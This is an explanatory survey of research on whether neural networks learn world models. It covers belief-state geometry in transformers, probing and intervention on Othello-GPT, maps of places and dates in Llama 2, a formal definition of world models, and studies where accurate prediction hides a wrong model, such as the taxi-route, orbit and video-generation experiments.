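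Another process emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit, so it can test whether a network represents the belief states or only those probabilities. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the network's representations of these belief states were. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements, while distances between next-bit probabilities accounted for only 31%. So the network kept information about the future that it did not need for its next prediction. The full geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers. This is consistent with the theory, because the last layer has to provide only the next prediction and can drop the rest.

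These experiments showed that the information was present, but not how the network computed it or whether its predictions depended on it. The processes were also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols.

### Larger models and ordinary text

Later work has moved from toy networks to real language models. Dai and colleagues found in 2025 that these models can predict sequences from hidden Markov models they weren't trained on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of six open models during this task. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters, each generated by one of 40 processes, most of them newly designed. The predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes could then recover the correct belief states, with an R²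 between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer (1 is a perfect fit). For two of the four families of processes, the activity contained more information about the belief state than the next-letter probabilities could explain.

They also intervened on the network, changing its internal activity to see whether its output would change as expected. Over the last ten letters, they replaced the model's belief state with one from a different sequence. The predictions shifted towards what the new belief state implied, which did not happen when they inserted a random one. This goes further than the 2024 work because it suggests that the models use the representation. But every belief state includes a prediction for the next letter, and that part alone may have caused the effect. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest influences later predictions. They also chose processes that the models could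 predict well.

Belief states have proved much harder to find in networks trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows the text's true hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many separate features, to search for groups of features arranged like belief states. Only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test, and the paper calls its findings preliminary. So there is good evidence that networks track belief states for artificial sequences, but little evidence that they do so for the text that language models learn from.

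### Limits that better training can reduce

The theorem applies to predictors that reach the lowest possible loss, and no real language model does. A predictor that comes close can still fail to distinguish two states. Suppose we change the two-state source so that a 1 follows a 0 with probability 0.51 instead of always. Merging the two states now raises the loss by less than 0.0001 bits per symbol, so a network could ignore the difference and stay very close to the lowest possible loss. The theorem also assumes that the true probabilities are known and never change, whereas a network has to estimate them from a limited amount of text in a language that keeps changing. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that we cannot infer from the analysis of ideal predictors how a network will handle sequences that it never saw in training.

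A full belief state for a board game or a natural language would also need far more numbers than a residual stream has, so a network has to compress it. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied one way of doing this in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five small processes side by side and combined their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. A joint belief state over all combinations varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate belief states need only 10 and lose nothing if each token gives separate information about each process. The trained network used about 11 dimensions, although some of the networks they tested had room for the joint version.

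They then replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the observer's beliefs about the five processes, because a random token is misleading about all of them at once, and separate belief states can't record such links. The networks still settled on the 10-dimensional form within a few hundred training steps. When there was a lot of noise, the networks slowly added dimensions later and recovered the lost accuracy. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards separate parts, meaning that they tend to represent the parts separately even when another solution predicts better. A network that falls short of the optimum can therefore be leaving out real connections, rather than tracking everything the ideal predictor tracks but less precisely.

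Even a network very close to the optimum can miss rare facts, such as the culprit's name in the detective novel. Another example is a rule that two medicines are dangerous together. Each time the rule applies, knowing it raises the probability of the right word from 1/64 to 1/2, which saves 5 bits. If it applies once in a million tokens, knowing it lowers the average loss by 0.000005 bits per token. Knowing the state of the two-state source lowered the loss by about 50,000 times as much.

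An optimal predictor would still encode the rule. Over ten trillion tokens of training text, the rule would come up ten million times and save 50 million bits, far more than it takes to state it. But log loss weights facts by how often they help predict the text, regardless of how much they matter to anyone, so a network with limited capacity may do better to use that capacity for more common patterns. The average loss would not reveal that the rule was missing, because a difference of 0.000005 bits per token is too small to notice among all the other differences between two networks.

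These gaps are practical limits, because more data, larger networks and longer training should shrink all of them, although no finite amount of training removes them completely.

### Limits that a perfect predictor would share

The theorem determines which distinctions an optimal predictor keeps, but not the form in which it keeps them. A stored table of whole pasts, like the one for tic-tac-toe, satisfies the theorem because it never merges two causal states. So does a transformer that has the whole text in front of it and does nothing with it until it has to predict. Shai and colleagues cite a case in which Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the three-bit process perfectly, yet its activity contained no linear representation of the belief states. The neat geometry in trained networks is therefore a discovery about training that the theorem alone could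 not have predicted. Researchers can still find out what form a particular network uses by examining it.

The theorem's other limit is that it is about the observed sequence, and different mechanisms can produce the same sequence, as with the two schemes for the planets. For example, two different machines can produce the two-state source's output. After each 1, the coin machine tosses a fair coin to decide whether to write another 1 or a 0, and after each 0 it writes a 1. The planning machine decides in advance how many 1s to write before the next 0. It chooses one with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8 and so on.

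Any given sequence is equally likely from either machine. An optimal predictor tracks the same two causal states in both cases and has the same loss of 0.667 bits. But the planning machine stores the number of 1s still to come, which the coin machine does not, so someone who looked inside it could predict the next symbols without error. The machines also respond differently to interference. If somebody swaps the fair coin for a biased one mid-run, the coin machine's behaviour can change at the next symbol, whereas changing how the planning machine chooses its plans has no effect until the current run ends. A network trained only on the sequences could not learn any of these differences, however much data it had.

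Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate any given process. Shai and colleagues expect networks to learn belief states over the smallest one, but the model that actually generated the data may be larger.

*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) starts from an older and more general version of the same difficulty. A mathematical transformation can turn any set of hidden variables into independent variables that follow the bell curve. Rotating these variables doesn't change their distribution, so we can rotate them and then reverse the transformation to get a new set of hidden variables. The new set fits the observations just as well as the true set, even though each new variable may be a mixture of several true ones, so we can't identify the true set from accurate prediction alone.

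Zhang and colleagues then ask whether an inductive bias towards simple functions could lead a network to recover the true hidden variables. They treat all variables as binary and measure a function's complexity by the largest number of inputs it multiplies together in any one term. For a network that learns a single task, recovering the hidden variables never makes the solution simpler than going straight from data to answer. With many tasks, the network can work out the hidden variables once and reuse them. This becomes the simpler option when the reductions in complexity across all the tasks add up to more than d², where d is the number of hidden variables. Under further assumptions about the tasks, Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with this bias recovers the true variables, though the result is sensitive to the network's architecture.

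Predicting varied text plausibly counts as many tasks, so this result gives Sutskever some support. But the proof assumes both that the network favours simplicity in some particular sense and that the true variables make the tasks simple in that same sense.

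## How a model of the world is looked for inside a network

Researchers cannot use theorems about ideal predictors to determine what a particular trained network contains, so they have to examine the network. They mostly rely on probing and intervention, the two methods used in the belief-state experiments.

### Probing and intervention

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that has only read lists of Othello moves keeps track of the board.

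1. The researcher runs the network on many games and records its internal activity after each move.
2. An ordinary program replays the same games and lists what is on every square.
3. The researcher trains a probe on most of these pairs, so that it learns to tell from the activity whether a given square is empty, black or white.
4. The researcher tests the probe on games that it has not seen.

For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies each number in the network's activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

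If the probe does well on new games, the activity contains the information, but the probe itself may have computed much of the board position. For example, if the activity recorded only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could still work out the board by replaying the game. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes. They also train the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose weights are still random, to see how much of the success comes from the input and the probe.

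Even a very simple probe can find information that the network never uses. To check for this, the researcher changes the network's activity until the probe's output is a different board, then checks which move the network predicts. If the probe's output now has a black disc on d4 instead of a white one, the network should predict moves that are legal with a black disc there. This test can show that the activity affects the prediction in the expected way, but it can't rule out that the network also reaches its answer in another way.

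### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied both methods to a small transformer they called Othello-GPT. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the middle four, which are filled at the start. Nothing in the data indicated that the squares form a grid or that there is a board. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

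After training on random games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. For the version trained on championship games, the figure was 5%. To test for memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network without the random games that began with it. On games with that opening, which the network could not have memorised, its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

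They then trained probes on each layer. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong at the best layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

The probe does better on the untrained network than one might expect because random weights still pass on some information about the moves, and a square is occupied if somebody has played there. A disc's colour is harder to work out because it depends on every flip since the disc was played. The nonlinear probe could identify the colour almost perfectly, but only with a trained network, so training must have added something that the probe could not work out alone.

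Li, Hopkins and colleagues intervened by taking an unfinished game, choosing a square, and adjusting the network's activity in small steps until the probe classified the disc there as the other colour. They had to repeat the change in several layers, because later layers also use activity from earlier moves, which still reflected the real game. In one example, the layer after the first change restored the disc's original colour.

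If the edited board allowed eight legal moves, the researchers took the network's eight most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. Scored against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 such errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the legal moves for these boards, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from something like a board.

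Editing one square at a time also showed which discs a prediction depended on. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the discs that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, predictions also depended on many other discs, as one would expect if the network had learned something about good play.

The linear probes had done poorly because they were trained to predict the wrong property of each disc. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Accuracy at the best layer rose from 75% to 99.6%.

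The network predicts moves for both sides, and the rules are the same for both, so it only needs to represent which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. The same internal direction then corresponds to "black" on Black's turns and "white" on White's. A linear probe for colour can't reverse its reading every other move, so it can identify empty squares but gets the colour of a disc right only about half the time. With about half the squares empty on average, its accuracy would be roughly 75%, which is what Nanda and colleagues found.

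A probe may fail simply because the researcher looked for the wrong feature. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that calculates gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. Whether this counts as a linear representation depends on which we consider the natural quantity, the distance or its square.

The linear finding also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned a disc over by adding the "mine" direction to the activity in each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02 errors. Probes could also detect which discs the latest move had turned over.

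From about the middle of the game, however, the network often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. When few empty squares are left, most of them are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions at this stage, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves.

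Much later work built on Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeats the test with seven language models, including Llama 2, and reports that all of them learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

### Maps of places and dates in Llama 2

Language models are harder to test than Othello-GPT, because nobody can list everything that a model of the real world should contain. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for two things that are easy to check, where places are and when things happened. They gave Llama 2 the names of 39,585 places around the world, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and recorded its activity at the last token of each name. They then trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from that activity. They did the same for the death years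 of 37,539 historical figures, and for smaller areas and shorter periods.

For the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, R² on names left out of the probe's training was 0.91 for world places, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.84 for years of death. It was only 0.36 for places in New York City, probably because most of them are obscure. Nonlinear probes were barely more accurate. Accuracy rose over the first half of the layers and was higher in larger models.

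Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe could score well even if the network had no map. If the network represents only which country a place is in, the probe could learn a latitude and longitude for each country from its own training data rather than from the network, and put every French town in the middle of France.

To test this, they held back one whole country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error for each place as the fraction of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. A perfect prediction scores 0, and guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when countries were held back. The probe tended to put unseen countries in the right direction but not in the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this only weak evidence for a real map, since the network might have features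 for regions that cross borders. The error rose less for dates, from 0.115 for known centuries to 0.119 for unseen ones.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose activity followed location or date. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they held one date neuron at various values while the model completed prompts that stopped partway through the year of a famous song, film or book, as in "was written in 19". Changing this neuron could change the predicted decade in every example they show, so the model uses at least some of its information about dates. They caution that a map or timeline is only an ingredient of a world model, because it does not represent how things change or what causes what.

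### Above, below and behind

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for a representation of space that a language model builds as it reads. They gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small post-trained model, sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly.

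They then looked at how the directions for these relations fit together. In ordinary space, "above" is the opposite of "below", and going diagonally up and right is the sum of going up and going right. When they reduced the activity to three dimensions, the directions behaved much like this. For diagonals in a plane, the sum of two directions was on average 6 degrees from the direction for the combined relation. In the full activity, the angle was 67 degrees, where 90 would mean no relationship. The geometry therefore describes a small part of the activity, which the researchers had selected because it captured the differences between relations.

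For the intervention, the researchers added one of these directions to the model's activity and asked it where the object was. Its answer matched the added direction in all 100 trials for each of "above", "below" and "left", and in 79 of 100 for "right", 62 for "in front of" and 5 for "behind", or 74.3% overall. The researchers suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it is spread over several tokens, but this doesn't explain why "behind" did much worse.

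Even the successes are hard to interpret, because an answer counted as correct if it named the right relation. Adding the "above" direction might move the object in an internal scene, or it might just make the word "above" more likely. If the cup had moved in such a scene, the model should also change its answers to other questions, such as whether the table is now below the cup. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, the researchers changed one disc and checked whether the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match. Tehenan and colleagues also didn't test movement, so their result is at most evidence of a state representation.

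### A definition that researchers can test

These studies all claim to have found a world model, or part of one, but by different standards. The 2025 definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who all co-wrote the Othello-GPT paper, is based on probing.

 The table shows its parts in two cases: Othello-GPT, and OpenAI's 2017 network for Amazon reviews with its "sentiment neuron".

| Part | Othello-GPT | Sentiment neuron |
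|---|---|---|
| World, W | The game in progress | Reviewers, their feelings and their writing |
| Observation, α | Writing down the moves | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| Data, X | The list of moves | The text of the reviews |
| Activity, Z | Activity in a middle layer | Activity of the neurons |
| Model, M | The contents of the 64 squares | Whether the writer is pleased |
| Output, Y | The next move | The next character |

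The network's calculation has two stages. The function f₁ turns the data into the activity, and f₂ turns the activity into the output. A probe g reads the model from the activity. A further function, φ₁, gets the model directly from the world, as a spectator does by looking at the Othello board, or a person does by judging a reviewer's mood. The activity contains a world model in the sense of Li and colleagues if

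φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world.

There are two paths from the world to the model. In one, the spectator looks at the board. In the other, someone writes down the moves, runs them through the first part of the network, and applies the probe. Both paths should give the same state for each of the 64 squares. Real networks make mistakes, so in practice approximate agreement is enough, and how close it must be depends on the case.

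Without further limits, every network would pass, because one could choose any function as g, call its output M, and define φ₁ as the path through the network. Li and colleagues therefore require g and φ₁ to come from classes of simple functions that researchers fix in advance. For g, the class might be linear functions, readings of a single neuron, or very small networks. Simplicity is harder to define for φ₁, because nobody has a mathematical description of the real world. Li and colleagues suggest functions that a person can understand and describe, and accept that this is somewhat vague.

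Li and colleagues add further conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it directly from the data, since otherwise the network may just have passed it on. For example, a single photograph of a pendulum shows its position but not its speed, while two photographs in quick succession reveal both. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Floris Takens that generalises this. Under mild conditions, a long enough run of single measurements contains the full state of a system. A probe could therefore find the state in a network that received such a run, even if the network did nothing with it.

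The sentiment neuron meets the condition if we apply it strictly. The probe reads one neuron, so the comparable test reads one character of the text, and no single character reveals the writer's mood. The result is less clear if the test can use a broader class of functions, because counting words such as "excellent" and "refund" already gives a fair idea of the mood.

Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" if no simple function can read it from the network's output. They do not mean that it appears suddenly in training. A sentiment label found inside a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative would not count, because the label is the network's output. The sentiment neuron counts because its network was trained only to predict characters. The belief states of Mess3 would not count, because the next-letter probabilities already determine them.

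Finally, a world model is "causal" if the output depends on it. Li and colleagues imagine activity in two halves, where one half contains a perfect model but the rest of the network reads only the other. To rule this out, they require a function φ₂ that predicts some aspect of the output from the model alone. In the 2017 study, the researchers held the sentiment neuron at a low value and the network wrote negative reviews, and at a high value it wrote positive ones. The neuron therefore determines the tone of the output but not the next character. If a model determined the entire output, it would be "causally complete", which Li and colleagues think unlikely for a system like ChatGPT. (A later study questioned how much the sentiment neuron contributes to prediction, but they consider its results unclear.)

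Othello-GPT does well on all these conditions. A linear function can't compute the colours from the moves, the board is not part of the output, and editing the network's representation of the board changes the predicted moves. The representation is probably not causally complete, since Li and colleagues accept that the network also uses brittle rules of thumb. The spatial study does worse. Its sentences state the relation, so a function that detects the word "above" in the text could match the probe. The answer in the intervention also names the relation, which makes it part of the output.

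### Is the map already in the words?

Li and colleagues doubt that the maps in Llama 2 are "learned" in their sense, because simple counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography. Towns in the same region appear near the same names, languages, dishes and kinds of weather. Word embeddings turn such counts into a fixed list of numbers for each word, and arithmetic on these lists can solve analogies. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen". According to *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), this structure is already present in the strongest patterns in the counts.

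Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show mathematically how a map can arise in this way. They assume that how often two words appear together depends only on how far apart they are in space or time:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(|xᵢ − xⱼ|),

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities, xᵢ and xⱼ are their positions, and C is some function of the distance. For example, April should appear with June about as often as September does with November, after allowing for how common each month is. They found that this describes real text well.

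Karkada and colleagues prove from this assumption that each main component of the word embeddings is a wave in the word's position. The slowest waves for the months, a sine and a cosine, arrange them in a circle. In embeddings of years, slow waves give the rough date and faster ones make it more precise, so a linear probe can combine them to read off the year. They found the same shapes in word embeddings and in large language models.

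The shapes survived even when every sentence that mentioned two months was removed. The time of year affects how often many other words appear, so the months could be ordered by how they relate to those words. This result partly supports Sutskever, since the statistics of text do carry traces of the world that produced it. But it also means a network could acquire this kind of map from very simple statistics.

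Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on the data of Gurnee and Tegmark. He replaced Llama 2's activity with the average of the word embeddings for each name, and trained the same kind of linear probe. R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for the location of places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, depending on the embeddings. With the Llama 2 models, it was 0.88 to 0.91 for location and 0.79 to 0.84 for years of death. So word associations account for a good part of the result, but a substantial part remains unexplained.

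Much of the gap comes from ambiguous names, since averaging the embeddings of "San" and "Jose" cannot show which San Jose is meant. Barenholtz therefore also used embeddings trained on Wikipedia, which have a separate list of numbers for each article. These matched the smallest Llama 2 model on years of death and Pythia-2.8B, another language model, on locations. But Wikipedia's editors had already identified the place or person each link referred to, which a language model has to do from the name.

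Barenholtz also found that Llama 2 beat ordinary word embeddings mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, both methods ordered the items poorly. Gurnee and Tegmark worried about this pattern, in which a high R² comes largely from getting the country right. It suggests that the map is much coarser than the headline figures imply.

These results do not show that the map fails the "learned" condition, which concerns the network's input. Llama 2 received only a name, and the letters in "Ulaanbaatar" do not contain the city's latitude, so the network had to store the associations from its training text in its weights. But the results do show that a probe's success is not enough to tell a map from a large collection of word associations. Barenholtz notes that interventions are outside the scope of his comparison, so it does not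 challenge the experiment with the time neuron. The objection also applies less to Othello-GPT, because the colour of a disc depends on the order of the whole game and not just on which moves tend to occur together.

### What the definition leaves out

The definition covers only state representations, so a network could satisfy every condition without having a transition model. Researchers can test for one separately. For example, in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers on possible and impossible sequences of actions in five simple planning domains and obtained transition models that standard planning programs could use.

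Li and colleagues also expect most world models in general-purpose systems to be "local", meaning they work only for some kinds of input. For instance, a language model might track objects accurately in short stories about boxes and keys but not in a legal contract.

The definition concerns the inside of the network, so the tic-tac-toe look-up table fails it despite making no errors. The table needs a row for every possible order of moves, about 550,000 in all, although the game has only 5,478 different positions. On average, about 100 rows lead to the same position, but nothing in the program connects them. If someone corrupted one row, the program would get the position wrong for that order of moves and right for all the others. The program's only internal activity is the number of the matching row, and a probe would have to contain the table itself to read the board from that number.

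## Accurate predictions from the wrong model

A trained network, like the tic-tac-toe table, could give right answers without connecting the different ways of reaching the same position. Tests on data like its training data would not reveal this. Several groups have therefore trained networks that predict almost perfectly, then tested them on tasks that require a correct model of the source.

### Taxi routes without a street map

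In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and used a map with 4,580 intersections to generate a route for each ride, written as a list of compass directions. The network was given the start, the destination and the directions so far, but never the map, and had to predict the next direction.

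A network trained on shortest routes passed the same kinds of test as Othello-GPT without learning the correct street map. For trips outside its training data, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. Nearly all its turns were legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from its activity 91% of the time.

But making legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Two different positions may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before their legal moves differ.

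The stricter tests are based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages. It implies that two states of a system differ only if some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. Causal states rest on the same idea, but they are distinguished by the probabilities of continuations rather than by their legality.

- To test whether a network treats the same state alike, they chose two different routes to one intersection, with the same destination. They sampled 30 continuations that the network allowed after one route. If any of these included a turn with a probability below 1% after the other route, the network failed on that pair.
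- To test whether it tells different states apart, they listed short continuations that are legal from only one of two states, and counted how many the network allowed after the right route and ruled out after the other.
- To test detours, they sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, and checked whether it still reached the destination.

They ran equivalent tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT. All scores in the table are percentages. The last four columns show how many routes or games stayed legal when each move had the stated chance of a detour.

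| Training data | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 10 | 20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 5 | 24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks through Manhattan | 50 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| Othello championship games | 0 | 27 | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 |
| Random Othello games | 98 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 99 |

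The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes should have no detour. The 69% in the first row is barely higher, so the network seems to have failed on almost every route that included one.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their program kept every intersection in its real place and added a false street only where a route made no sense without one. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers above other streets. Random errors do not explain this, because correct routes with errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one. The method assumes that all of a network's routes come from a single map, and the network may not have had one.

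The tests put networks trained on shortest routes at a disadvantage. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, so it would also do badly at telling states apart by which moves are legal. Routes with random detours hardly ever occur in such data either. The theorem about optimal predictors does not cover pasts with zero probability, so it does not imply that these networks would cope with detours, although a person with a street map easily would.

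The networks trained on random data seem to have done better because their data was more varied. Random walks and random games include the strange situations that a detour creates, whereas shortest routes and expert games mostly leave them out. The networks with random data also had far more of it, but quantity doesn't fully explain the difference. The network trained on routes with simulated traffic did no better than the one trained on shortest routes, though it was larger and had about ten times as many routes. The random-walk network's one poor score, 50% for treating the same state alike, depends partly on the cut-off. It rose to 79% when the researchers lowered the cut-off from 1% to 0.01%, and the network still told different states apart 97% of the time.

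Training a network to predict further ahead has helped only a little so far. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) used shortest routes to train a network to predict eight tokens at once and to keep those predictions consistent with its own later activity. Its score for treating the same state the same way rose from 10.8% to 14.3%, and the share of routes it completed with 1% detours rose from 69.2% to 73.3%. They also found that predicting several tokens at once can make illegal shortcuts more likely, because the network learns to represent states that share a destination similarly even if their next legal steps differ.

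### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network could repeat the step from Johannes Kepler to Isaac Newton. Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun and each planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

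Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) to predict the force on a planet. If the network had been predicting orbits using something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

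On a larger set of simulated systems, they ran a program that searches for a formula linking the forces the network predicted to the masses and the distance. Five random samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a control, they used a simple method that looks up the most similar known cases and has access to the true masses, positions and velocities. The search recovered Newton's law from this method's forces every time.

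A search of this kind will fit an odd formula to any set of poor predictions, and a different one to each sample. The five formulas therefore show that the network's forces follow no simple law, but not that the network contains five laws. The control also had an advantage. The force depends on a planet's mass, but in these simulations mass has almost no effect on the orbit, so it can hardly be inferred from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test orbit in the training data, so that only the distance was left to vary. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again returned a wrong formula.

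### The inductive bias probe

The same researchers devised a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. They fine-tune the network on many small, made-up tasks and examine its answers in cases that the examples did not cover. The probes in earlier experiments read the network's activity instead.

One of their test worlds is a line of positions. A walker starts at position 1 and can step left or right or stay, but can't step off either end. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences of steps, and record its outputs for other sequences. Then they draw new labels and start again from the original network.

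The table shows how three imaginary learners might answer over four rounds, with one digit for each round. The line has five positions.

| What the learner uses | "Right, stay" (position 2) | "Stay, right" (position 2) | "Right, right" (position 3) | Same position, same answer | Different position, different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The position | 1001 | 1001 | 1100 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
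| The last step | 1001 | 1100 | 1100 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 8 |
| The legal next steps | 1001 | 1001 | 1001 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 8 |

The learner that uses the position always gives the same answer for the same position. It gives different answers for different positions only half the time, because their random labels often match. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that a perfect learner scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0. Both measures are needed because a learner that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on the first.

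For orbits, where states vary continuously, a similar measure compares the network with a learner that uses the true masses, positions and velocities. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

On the line with five positions, every trained network always predicted legal steps. But the transformer scored only 0.48 for giving the same answer in the same state and 0.68 for giving different answers in different states. The best network, an older recurrent design called an LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

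In Othello, the transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, but the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 on this test. A transformer that started the same tasks with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this test, learning to predict Othello moves had not helped.

This seems to conflict with the taxi study, where the Othello network trained on random games did almost perfectly. But the taxi study tested the network on the moves it had been trained to predict, while the inductive bias probe tests what it learns from a hundred examples of a new task. The network's activity may contain an accurate representation of the board along with other information, such as the order of the moves, and fine-tuning can draw on either.

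Predicting random labels is also an unusual task. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on real questions about the board, the earlier training helped a great deal. The transformer that had learned Othello correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The result on random labels therefore shows that the network relies more readily on something other than the board, but it may still represent the board.

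### Rules of thumb in Othello

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping positions by their legal next moves, like the last learner in the table. To test this, they compared pairs of different boards that allow the same moves with pairs that allow different moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at telling boards apart when their legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. All five kinds of network showed the same pattern, both in Othello and on the line. Grouping positions this way is a natural shortcut for a network trained to predict the next move, but it blurs differences that affect later moves.

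Another network, fine-tuned to write out the whole board, often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. This is compatible with the success of linear probes on Othello-GPT. If its errors were independent, a probe that is right on 99.6% of squares would still make at least one mistake on nearly a quarter of boards.

Vafa and colleagues connect their results with a 2024 post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which examines the computations inside such a network. A bag of heuristics is a collection of narrow rules, each of which works in some situations. One rule might cover a disc in a particular column when the last move was next to it, and another might cover the same pattern one column over, where a person would use a single rule for both. Vafa and colleagues also cite a study that describes language models' arithmetic in the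 same way.

A bag of heuristics can still produce an accurate representation of the board. "Bag of heuristics" describes how the network works out the position, whereas the probes and interventions on Othello-GPT test whether it represents the position and uses it. The method matters mostly on unusual boards, where a general rule for turning over discs still works but a set of narrow rules can fail because none of them fits.

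### Copying the nearest video

Video generators produce clips from a written prompt or a few opening frames. Some developers describe them as simulators of the physical world, because objects in their clips fall, bounce and collide convincingly. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether such systems learn the laws behind these events. They generated training clips with a two-dimensional simulator, in which simple, untextured shapes moved according to laws such as inertia and the conservation of energy. The simulator gave them as much data as they wanted and the correct motion for every clip.

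The networks generalised perfectly to new clips of the same kind as the training clips. When the test clips combined familiar elements in new ways, performance improved as the researchers scaled up. When the clips lay outside the range of the training data, the networks failed. Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks were imitating the closest training example and had not learned general rules. Colour, which makes no difference to how an object moves in mechanics, counted most towards closeness, followed by size, velocity and then shape. This order suggests that if the training clips contained only red balls and blue squares, a blue ball would behave more like the blue squares.

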